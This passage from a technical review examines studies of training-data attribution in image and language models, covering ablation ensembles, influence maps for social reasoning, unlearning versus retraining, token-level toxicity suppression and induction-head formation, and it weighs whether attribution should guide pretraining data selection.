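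Measuring the radius normally requires a new model for every omission. Dai and Gifford avoided this by ablation, which they had already described in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). They trained several diffusion models on different subsets of the data and averaged their predictions. With four models, for example, each artist's work can go to a different pair, which allows for six artists. To remove an artist, they drop the two models trained on that artist's work. Every other artist's work was used to train at least one of the two that remain, because no two artists share a pair. The number of possible artists grows very quickly with the number of models. Twenty models, with ten for each artist, would be enough for 184,756 artists.

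Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images. The average radius fell roughly as a power law as the training set grew, a trend they named attribution decay. The trend also held when they removed all the images of one person or one artist.

A single image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, which could explain why the radius fell as the dataset grew. To check this, they kept the share constant by dividing a set of handwritten digits into 96 blocks and always removing one block. The radius still fell. It also fell when they trained 1,282 separate models on 256 or 1,024 digits instead of using ablation.

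However, few outputs were completely independent of every source. In a test with black-and-white digits, where an output can stay exactly the same, only 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed identical after every removal. The "often" in the paper's title therefore depends on counting small changes as no change.

Attribution decay also makes visual similarity a poor predictor of influence. One model trained on 50,000 artworks generated an image that most closely resembled a training image of a landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work from the training data left the generated image largely unchanged.

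These results come only from image models. Dai and Gifford conjecture that redundancy in the data causes the decay, which means other kinds of model should show it too, but they did not test any. Grosse and colleagues' finding that no single sequence accounted for a language model's behaviour is consistent with this. But redundancy varies a great deal within a text corpus. Thousands of pages show how to write a polite email, while an obscure birthplace may appear on only one. If a model learned the birthplace there, its answer could still depend on that page. Even very large image models occasionally produce near copies of individual training images.

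Dai and Gifford's results also do not rule out attribution to larger groups, but they suggest that for images, such a group would have to be broader than one artist's work.

### Mapping abilities to kinds of document

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, applied TrackStar to much larger groups of text. They studied OLMo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Ai2, which has released the model's full training corpus. An existing classifier sorted the corpus's web pages and PDFs into 24 topics, such as literature or health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or news articles. Each of the 576 combinations of topic and format is a bin.

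They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, about 5.7 million in total. The largest bin in the corpus has 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so a proportional sample would have included almost no documents from many bins. Equal samples allow a fair comparison of the average document in each bin, but they don't show how much each bin contributed to the model overall.

The queries came from four multiple-choice benchmarks:

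| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA, on everyday social situations | MMLU Social Sciences |
| Science and technology | ARC-Challenge, on school science | MMLU STEM |

For each benchmark, Matlin and colleagues averaged the influence scores over all queries and all sampled documents in a bin. They then standardised the 576 averages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Like Ruis and colleagues, they combined document gradients from the pretrained model with query gradients from a fine-tuned version.

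SocialIQA differed from the other three benchmarks. The formats that supported it most were customer support, FAQs and question-and-answer forums, and the topics of literature and social life also had positive scores. The other three, including the one on social science, were supported mainly by technical documentation and had negative scores for literature. SocialIQA's profile over the 576 bins correlated at no more than 0.22 with any of the others. The other three profiles correlated much more strongly with each other, though the paper gives the range as 0.53 to 0.86 in one place and 0.76 to 0.86 in another.

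One bin, customer support about literature, has a very large effect on these figures. It scored +16.0 for SocialIQA and −7.31 and −5.75 for the two MMLU benchmarks. The squares of SocialIQA's 576 standardised scores add up to 576, and this bin contributes 256, or 44% of the variation in its profile. If the paper's figures are ordinary Pearson correlations, leaving out the bin would raise SocialIQA's correlation with either MMLU benchmark from 0.22 to between 0.5 and 0.6. SocialIQA would still differ from the others, but by much less.

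Matlin and colleagues argue that the pattern does not come from one bin, because it also appears in averages over whole topics and formats. But those averages include the same bin, customer support pages about literature, which adds 0.67 to each of SocialIQA's scores for literature and customer support. The bin contains only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion classified documents. Many of them may be misclassified, since it is hard to say what customer support about literature would be.

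The taxonomy is also limited to web text, so the study left out the corpus's separate collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia, which make up about 13% of the documents. Those collections could contain some of the strongest support for the science benchmarks.

### Why unlearning is weaker evidence than retraining

To test whether the high-scoring documents mattered, Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to do worse on chosen text while trying to preserve its other abilities. For each topic, they unlearned the documents that scored highest for influence on a benchmark, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from unlearning random documents on the same topic.

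On SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents clearly did more damage than unlearning random ones. The evidence was weak for MMLU STEM, where the result depended on the statistical test, and MMLU Social Sciences showed no significant effect. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents tended to do slightly less damage.

Both sets of documents came from the same topic, so this comparison mainly tests the ranking of documents within a topic. A more direct test of the map would compare topics. For example, it could check whether unlearning literary texts harms SocialIQA more than unlearning industrial writing does, and whether the reverse holds for the science benchmarks.

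Unlearning also resembles the attribution calculation it is supposed to check. It changes the finished model's parameters to raise the loss on the chosen documents. If a document's gradient points the same way as the benchmark's, this change will also raise the loss on the benchmark, whether or not the model learned the ability from that document. The tail-patch score has the same weakness.

Retraining without the documents would let the model learn the same thing from other text. Unlearning doesn't, so it can make redundant documents look essential. It can also leave knowledge in the model that appears to have been removed. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper largely from the same group, cites studies in which suppressed knowledge came back after training on unrelated facts, and one in which unlearning damaged neighbouring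 knowledge. It concludes that unlearning can only screen candidates for a proper training experiment.

### Suppressing tokens instead of deleting documents

A document can also be too large a unit. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae, Carlini and Hong, 2025), which Matlin and colleagues use as their main example, describes an attempt to reduce a model's toxic output. The experiment began with a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of web text, and used EK-FAC to score each document's influence on the model's toxic completions.

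Deleting the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but also worsened the model's perplexity by 21% and its score on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, by 13%.

The document scores combined contributions from common function words, isolated outlier tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages. For example, a harmless document with 500 tokens that each contribute 0.01 would score 5 and rank above a document that scores 4 because of a short insult.

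Coalson and colleagues therefore scored individual tokens by their influence on toxic text and subtracted their influence on non-toxic text. For example, a word like "the" that scores 3 on both would end up at zero, while an insult that scores 4 on toxic text and 0.5 on non-toxic text would end up at 3.5. They then looked for dense clusters of very high-scoring tokens, about 2% of the text, and trained new models with a penalty for predicting those tokens. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters, without an unacceptable loss of fluency. The tokens chosen with the smallest model also worked for the larger ones.

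Unlike the failed attempt, the successful one selected tokens instead of documents and penalised them instead of leaving them out. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting examples worked far better than deleting them, which suggests that the second change may matter as much as the first. Matlin and colleagues also point out that all the models trained on the same slice of text, so it is unclear whether what the method learned about toxic text would carry over to a new corpus, or whether a simple token classifier would have done as well with less compute.

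### Tracing a component of the model

Influence scores for benchmarks are hard to interpret because benchmarks combine many abilities. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) replaced the benchmark query with one identifiable part of the model. The paper mainly studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely.

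Let f measure how well a head does this, and let θₛ be the head's own parameters. A little extra weight on a training sequence z changes f by approximately

−∇f(θₛ)ᵀ Gₛ⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ)

per unit of weight, where Gₛ is the EK-FAC curvature for those parameters alone. This is the usual influence function with f in place of the query's loss, so a positive value now marks a sequence that strengthens the head.

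Chen and colleagues tested the scores by repeating part of pretraining for Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored all the training data from the period when the heads form, then repeated that period with the original data order and random seeds. When they ignored the gradients of the highest-scoring sequences, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating those sequences made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random sequences had little effect.

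The influential sequences were often highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX or a repeated meaningless string. Chen and colleagues report that artificial data with similar patterns also sped up the formation of induction heads in models of several sizes. Strengthening the heads improved the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and weakening them reduced it.

This is stronger evidence than unlearning because the models trained on different data. It also shows the limits of redundancy more clearly than any of the language-model experiments so far. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the selected sequences, and they still developed noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the data. The top 10% of sequences accounted for up to half the total influence, but they were not necessary. Influence here mostly means influence on when a head appears,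 which the final model's scores cannot show.

The largest models retrained had 160 million parameters. For OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues examined the top-ranked sequences, which looked plausible, but did not test their effect.

### How influence changes during pretraining

If data can matter for the timing of an ability, its value should depend on when the model sees it. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured this without choosing any query. They defined a training step's contribution as the amount by which it reduces the squared distance to the model's final parameters. If a step moves the parameters from θ to θ + Δ, and θ* is where training ends, the contribution is

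‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − θ − Δ‖² = 2Δᵀ(θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

Suppose a model has one parameter, currently at 0, and training ends with it at 10. A step of 1 reduces the squared distance to the final value from 100 to 81, so its contribution is 19. A step of −1 increases the squared distance to 121, so its contribution is −21. Nishida and colleagues divided each step among the examples in its batch and used saved checkpoints to estimate each example's contribution.

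They applied this to 18 training runs of Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 checkpoints per run. Early in training, text about literature moved the models towards their final parameters more than text about science and technology did. In most runs, the order later reversed. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model they examined most closely, almost every example moved the model towards its final parameters for the first 70,000 of 143,000 steps. By the end, 8% to 10% of examples moved it away from them.

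The results for early training are the least certain. On the smallest model, the checkpoint estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with exact contributions late in training but only 0.62 near the start. The exact contributions were also calculated for plain gradient descent, while the models trained with Adam.

Distance between parameters is also a strange measure of learning because it counts a move in a flat direction, which barely changes the model's output, as much as an equal move in a steep one. A science text that contributes a lot by this measure late in training may not improve the model's knowledge of science. The measure is better suited to showing that the roles of different texts change during training than to deciding which texts to use.

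### Should attribution choose pretraining data?

Developers already choose pretraining data with tools that take less compute than gradient-based attribution. A perplexity filter runs a small language model over the text and keeps documents within a chosen range of difficulty. A quality classifier selects documents that resemble a trusted set. In a direct ablation, developers train small models on different mixtures of data and keep the mixture that works best.

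In their position paper, Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should guide these choices by helping to discover a property that makes text useful, such as its structure or style. They propose then building a selector for that property that needs little compute and could sort a new corpus without computing more gradients. They argue against giving more weight to documents that were influential in the past, because a document that helped build an ability may add nothing once the model has it, and one with no effect so far may become useful later.

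They report no experiments of their own, but they propose a test of their position. Researchers would look for a useful property in about 10 billion tokens, turn it into a selector and apply it to a separate pool of 20 billion. They would then train billion-parameter models on 10 billion selected tokens, with at least three random seeds. They would compare the selector with methods including perplexity filters and quality classifiers, giving each method the same total compute, including any spent on discovery. The new selector would have to improve the target ability more than the other methods do, without making the model noticeably worse at anything else. Failure for two different abilities would refute the position at that scale.

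The condition on compute is hard to meet because computing gradients for 10 billion tokens takes about as much compute as training on them. A competing method whose selector uses almost no compute could therefore train on roughly 20 billion tokens instead of 10. If the researchers computed gradients at all ten of the checkpoints they propose to save, the competing method could train on about 110 billion tokens, repeating the pool several times. The test is arguably too strict here, since it counts all the compute used for discovery against one training run, even though a reusable selector is meant for many.

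Direct ablation has the strongest case of the options that need less compute, because it measures the effect of the data instead of estimating it. The social-reasoning study used about 37,000 GPU-hours, including sorting the corpus into bins and all the unlearning runs. At the processing speed assumed earlier for C4, training a billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about 42 GPU-hours, so training 576 such models, each without one of the bins, would take about 24,000. Removing a tiny bin would have no measurable effect, and the results might not hold for a larger model. But a developer who only wants to know whether more literature would improve social reasoning could find out with a few runs. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) warns against reading the study itself as a recipe for improving social reasoning.

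Perplexity filters and classifiers are less direct, but they take very little compute. Running a 125-million-parameter model over a text takes about a twenty-fourth of the operations needed to compute a billion-parameter model's gradients for it. These methods avoid the approximation errors of influence scores but have their own errors. Matlin and colleagues cite studies in which quality classifiers disagreed with direct measures of usefulness. They also cite studies in which unfiltered text eventually worked better than filtered text, because the filtered text ran out and the model had to train on it again.

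Those failures leave room for a better method, but they do not show that attribution is one. Some influence-based selectors have improved models at equal compute and others have made them worse, according to the position paper, but none identified which property of the text was responsible. Attribution seems most likely to be worthwhile where a category contains both helpful and harmful text, as in the toxic-language experiment at the level of tokens. Ablating the whole category directly would then show little effect and would not reveal which part to keep.
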